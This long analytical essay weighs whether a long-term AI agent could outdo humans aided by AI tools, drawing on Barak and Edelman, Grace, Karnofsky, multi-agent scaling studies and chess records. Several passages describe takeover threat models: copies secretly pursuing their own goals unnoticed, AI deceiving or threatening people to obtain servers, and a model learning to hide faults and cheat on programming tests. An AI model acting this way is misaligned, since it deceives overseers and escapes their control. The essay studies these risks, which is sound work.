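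A reader suggested that the skill needed for the best possible forecast may keep rising the further ahead one looks, because even very chaotic systems have some hidden structure. The benefit of being more intelligent than somebody else, however, peaks in the middle. Two forecasters will both be right about tomorrow and nearly useless about the distant future, so the better one gains most somewhere in between. The comparison between agents and people with tools therefore depends largely on whether the decisions that settle a conflict lie in that middle range. Barak and Edelman think that strategy mostly lies beyond it.

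They also think people could get much of a long-term AI's ability without its goals. Researchers might extract useful parts from it, much as the chess program Stockfish adopted ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists centuries to develop. An AI could similarly explain a good plan to people who would never have thought of it, unless the plan, like some queen sacrifices in chess, is too hard for people to follow even with an explanation.

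### Cognitive scores in Sweden

Barak and Edelman argue that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence. As evidence, they reproduce a table of data from Dal Bó and co-authors on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. They believe the politicians and chief executives in the table make decisions over longer horizons than the other professionals do.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
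|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

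The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as the doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. They accept that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt it because the pay is already so high.

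Data on the intelligence of chief executives don't establish that extra intelligence helps less at the top. People reach the top of a company through a combination of qualities, so their average on any one quality is less extreme than on the total. Suppose success depends equally on twelve independent qualities, including intelligence, charisma, energy and luck, and that chief executives are 3 standard deviations above average on the total. Their average on each quality will be 3/√12, or about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is almost exactly the figure for intelligence among the heads of large Swedish companies. In this example, more intelligence always helps as much at the top as in the middle, but very intelligent people are rare and most of them lack some of the other eleven qualities.

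People also choose their own careers. Clever eighteen-year-olds may prefer medicine to management, which would raise doctors' average intelligence score however much intelligence management requires. Among chief executives, intelligence scores rise with company size, as one would expect if intelligence mattered for the job, although larger companies may select for intelligence without benefiting much from it.

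Finally, all these men were within the normal human range. The difference between 0.85 and 1.2 standard deviations is tiny compared with the gap people worry about between humans and advanced AI. The table is reasonable evidence that intelligence isn't the only thing that gets people to the top, but very weak evidence about how well a far more intelligent system would do there.

### How much a chief executive can read

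Another criticism is that a person can take in much less information than an AI could. One commenter on the essay gave the example of Amazon, whose founder, Jeff Bezos, could perhaps read 1,000 pages a day of company reports that other people had condensed for him. An AI chief executive could study the underlying records directly, which the commenter estimated at about 30 million times as much information. It might notice patterns in customers' behaviour, or chances for two departments to work together, that are missing from the summaries.

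Short-term AIs could find many of these patterns and report them to a human chief executive. But if the executive has to weigh all the reports, their reading speed limits the firm. If the executive just accepts the recommendations, the short-term AIs are jointly running the company, and the human is in charge only in name.

An outcome between these two is possible. Most of the commenter's patterns would improve pricing and advertising, where results come quickly, so a chief executive could delegate those decisions and lose little control. The commenter's argument is strongest if the few large decisions also depend on details that get lost in summaries. Barak and Edelman would expect the benefit of extra detail to shrink quickly in those decisions, but neither side has evidence about how quickly.

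Barak and Edelman are sceptical about manipulation too. They point out that being much more intelligent than a dog doesn't make it easy to take away its bone. A commenter replied that a person is much better at this than another dog is, for example because the person can offer the dog something it wants more. Experiments since 2022 have also found AI systems more persuasive than people in some settings.

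### Planning without foresight

Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that fixes every move in advance, but much less of one to an agent that observes what has happened and plans again. If errors double every two days, an agent that takes a new measurement every day faces only one day's growth between measurements, a factor of about 1.4, even in the tenth year. Sailors similarly cross oceans without knowing the winds three weeks ahead, because they know where they want to go and can adjust the sails.

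One commenter described an AI that writes a plan for long-term profit, carries out the first step and then writes a new plan. Each task is short-term, but the AI behaves as though it had a long-term goal. It might also collect money and influence without a specific plan for using them, because they are useful in almost any future. The commenter thought that this could eventually enable it to disempower people, even if it was no better than they were at long-term planning.

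People with tools can also adjust their plans and save money. Barak and Edelman's AI adviser would help a chief executive do this, one measurable step at a time. So if elaborate strategies are worthless, humans don't lose by lacking them, and the advantage goes to whoever notices changes and responds sooner. A person may respond quickly enough in a company that sets its strategy once a quarter, but may respond too late to a cyberattack, for example because they are asleep.

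According to a published reply to Grace's essay, arguments for AI risk need only some tasks to have headroom, not most. Some valuable tasks must have enough that people keep building more capable systems. The reply adds that contests can keep raising the level people want, since a rival who has AI is harder to beat than one who doesn't. The arguments also need headroom in takeover itself, meaning that AI could become better at taking control than people are at preventing it.

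The reply treats both points as obvious to most of its readers and gives little argument for them. The first is easy to accept, but the second is much of what Grace is asking about, because the people doing the preventing will also have better tools. Still, the reply is right that examples like forks and noughts and crosses don't settle the question. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay similarly argued that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that humans couldn't match.

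### Short training and long goals

Barak and Edelman also expected training to favour short-term AI. If a system gets a reward only after a series of actions, and any action might lead to a dead end, successful attempts become exponentially rarer as the series gets longer. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survive 1,000 steps. A system learning to run a company also can't return to an earlier point and try again, as a chess program can.

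They thought developers would therefore train powerful systems on tasks with quick results, such as predicting the next word in a text. As in Barak's reply to Gwern, most of a system's ability would come from this training, and little from experience in a job. An average worker might read about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion, which would take the worker about 500,000 years to read. The essay says 5 million years, apparently by mistake, but the argument works with either number.

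They argue that short-term training won't reliably produce a long-term goal unless that goal helps with the short-term task. They give the example of a language model that starts repeating the word "blah". The first few repetitions are very unlikely and would score badly, but after about ten of them the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model that maximized its total score over a whole text would write "blah" forever, because the later gains would outweigh the early losses. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded it for predicting each word of human writing.

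A commenter described how a long-term goal could arise anyway. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer for software that looks good in its first hour of use. The AI may learn to hide faults, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did when it cheated on programming tests. Months later, the company discovers some of these faults and trains the AI not to produce them. The AI might then learn to be honest, or it might learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that somebody would eventually discover, which requires it to care about what happens months or years later. The commenter's wild guess was a 40% chance of significant problems with this sort of tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

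The reply was that companies would notice and dislike the cheating well before it became catastrophic, because it would cost them money. The disagreement is mainly about whether people can trust the AI systems on their own side. This matters for the comparison because the human chief executive's advantage depends on having AI engineers that aren't pursuing other goals.

### What has changed since 2022

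Some of the essay's premises about AI are now out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that by far the most exciting advances had come from other methods. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematical problems, write software and operate computers. Models still learn a great deal from predicting the next word, but that is no longer all of their training, since a model may take many steps before it receives a reward.

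The essay also described short-term AI as only partly built and unable yet to replace a software engineer. Agents can now finish whole programming jobs without a person choosing the steps, as Claude did for Clark. This fits the essay's forecast that AI would surpass people in technical fields like software engineering and hacking. Programming is also the kind of work the essay predicted would suit AI best, because a machine can often check the result straight away. The exponential problem remains, but developers can reduce it by choosing tasks that a model already completes some of the time, or by rewarding partial progress.

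A programming job that takes a day is still a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense. Their main claim is about strategies that take years to produce results, and current agents haven't existed long enough for anyone to see how they perform over a decade.

The choice of opponent, humans aided by machines, has held up better. The question in Understanding AI is whether the best AI will become much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. A person playing chess against a computer can run another copy of the same program, play its moves and expect to win about half the time. The reviewer expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and expects rival companies to have something similar within a few months.

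If so, an agent would have to gain a decisive advantage during those months, in tasks where slightly greater intelligence makes a large difference. But in the chess example, the person only moves the pieces, and can keep up only because play stops until they move.

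## Comparing one agent with an organisation or a society

A person with a chess program is still one person, and people get most of their power from living among billions of others. Grace thinks the usual case for AI takeover overlooks this source of human success. It often starts from the idea that humans came to dominate other species because they were more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would come to dominate humans.

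### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. Intelligence produced much of what Bob enjoys, but mostly the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his and passed on their discoveries. Bob can also use banks and instant messaging to coordinate with far more people than Alice, who might occasionally attend a big meeting of several tribes.

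On this view, a machine that was only as intelligent as a human, and had no access to other people's knowledge, would do about as well as Alice. With access, a machine twice as intelligent as any human could buy more of the technology everyone else buys, but it wouldn't have technology twice as good. Creating much better technology takes a great many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that an entity probably has to be the size of a society to achieve what societies achieve.

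Barak and Edelman similarly claim that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement since the development of language. They think the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton had more earlier work to build on. People had much the same brains during the scientific revolution as hunter-gatherers did, yet by Barak and Edelman's figures it increased the distances people can measure a trillion-fold and economic output 10,000-fold, as far as such different economies can be compared.

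All this is a good reason not to expect much from an agent that starts with nothing, but a language model has already learned from a large part of what people have written. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily be better than humans at extracting information from this writing and at coordinating, which would leave them at least as likely to outperform people. They might still lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as habits that workers copy from one another or solutions built into a factory's machines. But they could probably acquire much of this too if people gave them the jobs those workers do.

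The history also concerns differences between humans, who all have roughly the same kind of brain. A chimpanzee in Bob's house wouldn't learn to order drinks, however much knowledge surrounded it. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans' ability to pass on knowledge matters more than their greater individual intelligence. They may be right, but that ability depends on having a human brain. A machine might have some further ability that let it use the same knowledge much better.

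Grace allows an exception for tasks that depend on the best individual. A hundred thousand people can dig a much longer canal than one person can, but they may not be able to prove a harder theorem. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve one either, so the first AI that can is better than all of humanity, though only slightly better than the best mathematician.

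### Are corporations superintelligent already?

Grace also objects by comparing AI systems to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual. If those traits were enough to make an AI system an existential threat, corporations should be one too. Corporations cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control, so anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain how.

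Nate Soares said that humans can't be stacked into a superintelligent corporation, but that if they could, people would need to give it good values too. According to the published reply to Grace's essay, a corporation employs only a small part of humanity, its staff only partly share its goals, and they lose a lot of effort to coordination, so it has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else.

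*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that corporations are the wrong comparison, because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful. This makes Grace's analogy less reassuring, since governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals.

Yudkowsky's answer, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, depends on whether people can divide up the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft, playing Go in 2010, could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team open to the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.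 Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can combine many people's forecasts of things that will soon be known, but nobody has a comparable method for combining their strategies.

However, the Go example leaves out tools. An ordinary Microsoft employee with a good Go program could now beat the world champion. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. By that definition, Microsoft can now play superhuman Go even if none of its staff have got better at the game. If a similar tool existed for corporate strategy, the difficulty of combining human strategies would matter much less.

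### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is especially good at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals can't.

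The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* adds that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

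Organisations come closest to the collective form, though adding people may bring steeply diminishing returns. A commenter on the guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly cancelling out the growth in the number of scientists. He blamed poor organisation, because scientists can't read most of each other's work. Others thought earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each of his experiments had to be much more complicated than the last. The commenter hadn't put his data online, and the thread didn't settle the matter. AI systems that can read everything could speed up science a great deal if poor organisation is the cause, but even a million AI scientists would face harder and harder problems if the easy discoveries have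 already been made.

Organisations can make up for some of their slowness by preparing fast responses in advance, as Drexler noted of nuclear strategy. In the reading guide's example, an employee at a Target shop can respond to someone stealing chewing gum as quickly as any individual, because the company arranged the response months earlier. Preparation helps much less with unexpected events.

Barak and Edelman doubt that quality is a separate form. They compare speed to a processor's clock speed and collective intelligence to running many processors at once, and suggest that quality probably emerges when a system has enough of both. They also draw on the idea of universality in computer science. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each following a simple rule that depends only on its neighbours. With a suitable rule and enough cells, it can carry out any computation that another computer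 can. Its limits then come from the resources of the whole system rather than the simplicity of each cell. Barak and Edelman think something similar became true of humans once people could combine their work through language, printing and the internet.

A computation can be possible, though, and still take far too long. Suppose a language model needs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. If a billion people each did one operation every ten seconds, without mistakes or delays in passing on results, they would take nearly three hours per word. The universality argument is therefore much more convincing for people with computers than for people alone.

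If a group of people has non-agentic machines as capable as the agent, the machines can supply good answers that the people couldn't have found themselves, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, if ten thousand average physicists had a machine that proposed general relativity, they could check that the theory explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But a company can't check a long-term strategy this way before following it.

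### One agent or a million copies

Grace's comparison with the Manhattan Project assumes that there is one machine, or only a few. Karnofsky challenged this assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay about what AI systems could do if they tried to overthrow humanity. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can use the same computers to run many copies. The calculation is a simple division:

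copies running for a year = operations used in training / operations one copy needs per year.

If training an AI took 10^30 operations and running a copy took 10^14 per second, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate, adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million copies, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that these copies could defeat humanity even if none were more intelligent than a person, especially if they earned money and bought more computers.

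In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a future model that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. On work that splits up easily, even one million such copies could do as much as 10 million to 100 million people. Comparing one agent with an institution may therefore amount to comparing two institutions.

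People could run just as many copies as tools, if they had the computers, but somebody would have to decide what each copy did next. If each copy works for five minutes and then waits one minute for a decision, one person can keep six copies busy. A million copies would then need about 170,000 people, which a very large company could manage. If the copies become 50 times as fast but each decision still takes a minute, each copy works for six seconds and then waits a minute. A million copies would then need about 900,000 people, and each copy would spend 91% of its time waiting. The copies would do one-eleventh of the work they could do as agents. People could avoid most of the delay by letting the copies choose their own steps, but the copies would then be directed agents.

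It also matters how many of the copies are trying to take over. Grace says the outcome depends on the total amount of AI thinking, and on how much of it serves the AI systems' own goals and goes towards gaining power. Suppose there are 100 million copies working at human speed, 1% of them have such goals, and those copies can spend a tenth of their time pursuing them unnoticed. That is equivalent to 100,000 full-time workers, about as many as the Manhattan Project had. They would have to hide the work while billions of people and the other 99 million copies carried on with their own jobs.

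### How well copies work together

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The company would pay once to train an expert and could then run thousands of copies. A central model would learn from everything the copies saw. The copies could exchange the numbers that represent ideas inside a neural network instead of putting those ideas into words, so they would lose little information.

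Patel quotes Gwern's explanation that excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who aren't interchangeable and can't be copied. An AI company could copy a successful team, or the whole firm. Patel also expects it to escape the principal–agent problem, in which employees pursue something other than their employer's interests. However, he gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and he expects the principal–agent problem to get worse between the AI executives and the shareholders, who would know far less than the executives.

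Copies of one model may have the same habits and values but different objectives. Two copies negotiating for rival companies, for example, should aim for different prices. They might still collude, but we can't conclude that they would just because they are identical.

Groups of present-day agents also work together much less smoothly than Patel's imaginary company. One difficulty is that copies tend to give the same answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this with an effective team size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the actual group. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ between their answers, the effective size is

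N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The table shows what happens if the correlation stays the same as the group grows.

| Number of agents | Effective size, ρ = 0.01 | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand agents are hardly better than a hundred. Discussion can make this worse, because agents tend to conform when they see each other's answers, and if they all agree, the effective size is 1. But the formula applies to agents answering the same question. If ten thousand copies each write a different part of a program, their work isn't wasted just because they would all have written any given part the same way.

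Making a group of agents more varied can help more than making it larger. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two different agents did as well as or better than sixteen identical ones across seven benchmarks. A team of people and machines already has some variety, but a developer can also get it by combining several AI models.

The benefit of a larger group also depends on the task, for AI agents as for human teams. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found this in teams of up to 30 agents, using a classification of tasks that the psychologist Ivan Steiner devised for human groups. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if any member finds the answer and the group adopts it. If 30 agents each have an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.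 If they all fail on the same problems, the chance stays at 10%. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates, which cancels out individual errors but not shared ones.

Coordinating more agents takes more computation and can make results worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding copies of a model at first improved results and then made them worse. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadrupled the amount of text they processed. In logical reasoning, the accuracy of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 27.45% as the group grew from one agent to eight.

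*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total but worked less efficiently. By the paper's measure, efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

A better structure may reduce some of these problems but add coordination overhead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations across six benchmarks, allowing each the same amount of text for reasoning. The type of team with the least coordination overhead, 58%, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Another type amplified them by a factor of only 4.4 but had an overhead of 285%. However, error amplification didn't significantly predict how well a configuration performed, so amplification by a factor of 17.2 may be less harmful than it sounds.

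Shared errors could be more dangerous outside a benchmark. In a conflict, a trick that fooled one copy of a model might fool them all. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies agents in financial markets, where each agent's trades change the prices that the others see. If copies wrongly judge a share to be overpriced, they sell together, the price falls, and they may take the fall as a reason to sell more. Adding copies doesn't average the error away. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the average error of a million agents still has about a tenth of the variance of one agent's error.

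Human organisations have many of the same weaknesses. The Ringelmann effect was first found in people pulling on a rope, who each pulled less hard as the group grew. People who all rely on the same AI tool will also tend to share its errors, unless they use their own judgement. The experiments on AI agents mostly compare groups of agents with smaller groups or single agents, so they don't establish whether a thousand agents would coordinate better or worse than a thousand people using the same model as a tool. Several of the models tested are also old, and newer ones may cooperate better.

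In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), the network scientist Petter Holme doubts that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent just because human societies achieve more than individuals. Groups also produce collective stupidity, which he suggests might currently cancel out their collective intelligence. He also warns against relying on analogies with human society, since AI systems may develop in very different directions. That warning applies as much to Grace's argument from human history as to predictions of enormously capable AI companies.

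### Rights, property and physical reach

People can own houses, sign contracts and vote. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* points out that corporations can't vote but have many of the other legal rights that people have. Grace notes that an AI system may have no such rights, and that the money it earns may go to its owner. An agent that does brilliant work for a company could make the company rich without gaining any power itself. She allows that it might still gain a little influence, for instance by writing advertisements that sell the product but also slightly further its own goals.

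Karnofsky thinks AI systems could get around their lack of property. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or deceive a company into believing that its servers were doing ordinary work. He accepts that people's ability to shut down servers would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population of AI systems to find somewhere safe from shutdown. Finding such a place is easier to imagine if the systems are already spread across the economy than if they all run in a few guarded data centres.

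An agent also has no body. In Amodei's description, it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, but might have to wait for the physical world to respond. Human organisations already have factories, armies and people who can walk into a data centre and cut the power. Karnofsky expects people to give AI systems much of this power, because it is profitable to let them run companies, robots and perhaps military drones. A company that put agents in charge would already have the bank account and warehouse that an agent working alone would have to acquire.

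## Evidence from chess and Go

Chess removes most of these physical and legal differences. Neither side needs a warehouse or a body, and both start with the same pieces. Some tournaments let people consult a machine, so chess has an unusually long record of people with tools competing against machines and against each other. A chess engine is a program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. It can play alone as an agent, or a person can use it as a tool.

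### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Under the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 10/11, or about 0.91. Because a draw counts as half a point, a player can score 0.91 per game by winning 91 of 100 games and losing 9, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

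Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to it 3½–2½ in 1997. According to *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio 2018), no human could seriously threaten the best engines by about 2005. It puts their rating at 3,300, while the best humans have about 2,850. A lead of 450 points gives an expected score of 0.93 per game. The two scales may not match, because the engines earned their ratings by playing one another, but nobody doubts that an engine is far better than an unaided person.

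### Teams of people and engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed advanced chess, in which each player consults an engine but chooses the moves. He drew the first match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, with an hour each per game. Kasparov later recalled beating Topalov 4–0 without engines about a month earlier. Six games are very little evidence, but the result is what one would expect if the engines cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

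In 2005, a series of online "freestyle" chess tournaments began, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs playing as ZackS won the first one, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The same year, the German correspondence player Arno Nickel played a match lasting many months against Hydra, then the strongest chess supercomputer. He won two games and drew the third, although his rating in ordinary chess peaked at only 2,128. So a person with tools could still beat a very strong machine, and skill at using engines apparently mattered more than skill at chess.

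It is hard to say when people stopped adding anything to chess engines' play. No one seems to have run a proper test, which would enter the same engine on the same hardware many times, with and without a person. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others had difficulty seeing any major advantage in having a person on the team. In 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a team with a good operator could beat the best machines. That year an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-machine team came third. But one tournament isn't enough to separate the effect of the people from differences in hardware, software and luck.

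Gwern's claim that people eventually made their engines lose is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is anecdotal. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one player cited a recent loss by a person playing with an engine as evidence that engines could still improve. Another replied that even a weak engine immediately scores the losing move as a blunder worth six pawns, so the person must have overruled the engine. This example shows how human review can introduce errors, but we can't infer from it how often people also prevented them.

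### Correspondence chess

The best data come from correspondence chess, where players send each other moves over months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines and gives players 50 days for every ten moves, so a person can spend days on a decision without the delay hurting their side.

The ICCF's world championship finals now produce almost nothing but draws. The 33rd final had 126 draws and 10 wins, according to Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All ten wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reported that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws".

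| Final | Dates | Finished games | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 17 (one player lost 13 of them) |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 10 (all because of a player's death) |
| 34th | Began December 2024 | About 57 of 105 | All | None |

The figures for the 32nd final are from *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum post, and agree with the published results. The player who lost 13 games may not have been outplayed. A commenter in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* ran a couple of his lost games through an engine, found the final positions even, and suspected special circumstances. Excluding his games, the final had 116 draws and 4 decisive games.

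A run of 126 draws is strong evidence that decisive games are very rare. If one game in 40 were normally decisive, the chance of 126 draws in a row would be about 4%. In the 1960s, by contrast, Hans Berliner won the 5th championship with 12 more wins than losses.

The draws show that people with engines have become extremely hard to beat, but not whether the people contribute anything. An engine with no person might also draw every game, or it might lose a few. A commenter on the Lichess forum suggested entering the ICCF and playing whatever move the engine Stockfish chose after three minutes, but didn't know anyone willing to make the effort.

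### What a champion says he adds

Jon Edwards won the 32nd ICCF World Championship final on a tie-break, after four players each finished with two wins and no losses. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says that running an engine on a laptop isn't enough to match such players. He says the best players use their computers to test ideas that people have found, and don't let the computers choose the moves.

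Edwards's clearest example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On his 12th move, Edwards played a bishop move that engines rated poorly, even after days of computation, because it seemed to lose a knight. But Edwards had written a book about one type of bishop sacrifice, and he saw that playing it a few moves later would win. He knew to have the engine analyze that later position, and its evaluation confirmed the win.

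Wolff Morrow, the American correspondence champion whom Nastasio interviewed in 2018, described similar work. He would play out an engine's suggestions, go back, and make it examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He thought a person who merely copied an engine could get a fairly good rating but wouldn't reach the top.

However, these accounts mostly concern older engines. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) wrote that everything had changed in about two years, as engines adopted neural networks to judge positions. He thought a human's main remaining hope was to manoeuvre slowly in positions with locked pawns, because such plans are too long for an engine to calculate.

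Edwards tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to force one of Osipov's pawns down the board. It took 37 moves to get the pawn to its first square. He believed he could force it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn. Of his two wins in the final, one came from a clerical error, so at most one could have come from better analysis.

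Others were less sure that people had nothing left to add. A player using the name Thomas A. Anderson, also the name of the best-placed human in the 2017 freestyle tournament, wrote in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021) that the new engines had closed some gaps but not all. The next two finals suggest that any remaining gaps are too small for top players to win games by exploiting them.

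Better hardware may also have stopped mattering. Edwards had two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he blamed a poor result by the Russian team mainly on sanctions that kept it from getting powerful computers. Yet three Russians were among the ten players who shared the next world title. In *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?*, an engine enthusiast reported going undefeated with a laptop processor, after needing nearly 200 watts to do the same a couple of years earlier.

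### Why extra strength stops winning games

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player loses only after making an error that turns a drawn position into a lost one. A stronger opponent can make such errors more likely by setting difficult problems.

A simple model shows what happens as these errors become rare. Suppose the stronger player makes a losing error in a fraction q_A of games and the weaker player in a fraction q_B. If exactly one of them errs, the other wins, and otherwise they draw. The stronger player's expected score is

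½ + (q_B − q_A)/2.

In every row of this table, the stronger player makes one-tenth as many losing errors as the weaker one. The last column is the Elo lead that would predict the same score.

| Weaker player's error rate | Stronger player's error rate | Stronger player's expected score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 0.68 | 131 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.545 | 31 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5045 | 3 |

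Against someone who makes a losing error once in 100 games, even a perfect player would score only 0.505, by winning that game and drawing the other 99. A player who makes a tenth as many losing errors as this opponent would therefore score barely above 0.5.

Draws had become more common long before neural networks. The Spectator (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match were decisive, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches.

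Elo ratings also become less informative when everybody draws. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a fixed number. With K = 10, a player who draws with someone rated 200 points lower loses 10 × (0.76 − 0.5) = 2.6 points, and the opponent gains the same amount. If the two keep drawing, their ratings will converge even if one is much better at analysing chess.

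### Unbalanced openings

Engines can still beat each other if they don't start from the normal position. The Top Chess Engine Championship starts games from openings chosen by people. According to an explanation on the Lichess forum, organisers look for positions where White's advantage is worth about one pawn, so that a win and a draw are roughly equally likely. Each pair of engines plays each opening twice, swapping colours.

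Both games end in draws if the opening is too balanced, and White wins both if it's too lopsided. Near the boundary between a draw and a win, a stronger engine may win with White and draw with Black, taking the pair 1½–½. The same commenter says that reducing the advantage from 1 pawn to 0.8 would make almost every pair two draws. Stockfish's developers measure its progress using games that start from similar unbalanced positions.

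Chess engines have continued to improve, but the improvement affects the result only from a narrow range of positions. A conflict between an AI agent and people with tools could be similar. A more capable agent may gain nothing from its extra ability if the people start with a comfortable margin of safety, but a small difference in ability can decide the outcome if they start close to losing. We can't infer from chess which of these situations a real conflict would resemble.

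A different scoring system could also make extra strength count, by giving different values to positions that are now equally good. Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, proposed awarding ¾ of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent or ends with a bishop or knight against a lone king. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes a later test tournament that used another system for distinguishing between draws.

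### One player against a crowd

In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They could discuss the position and use chess programs, and they chose each move by a plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

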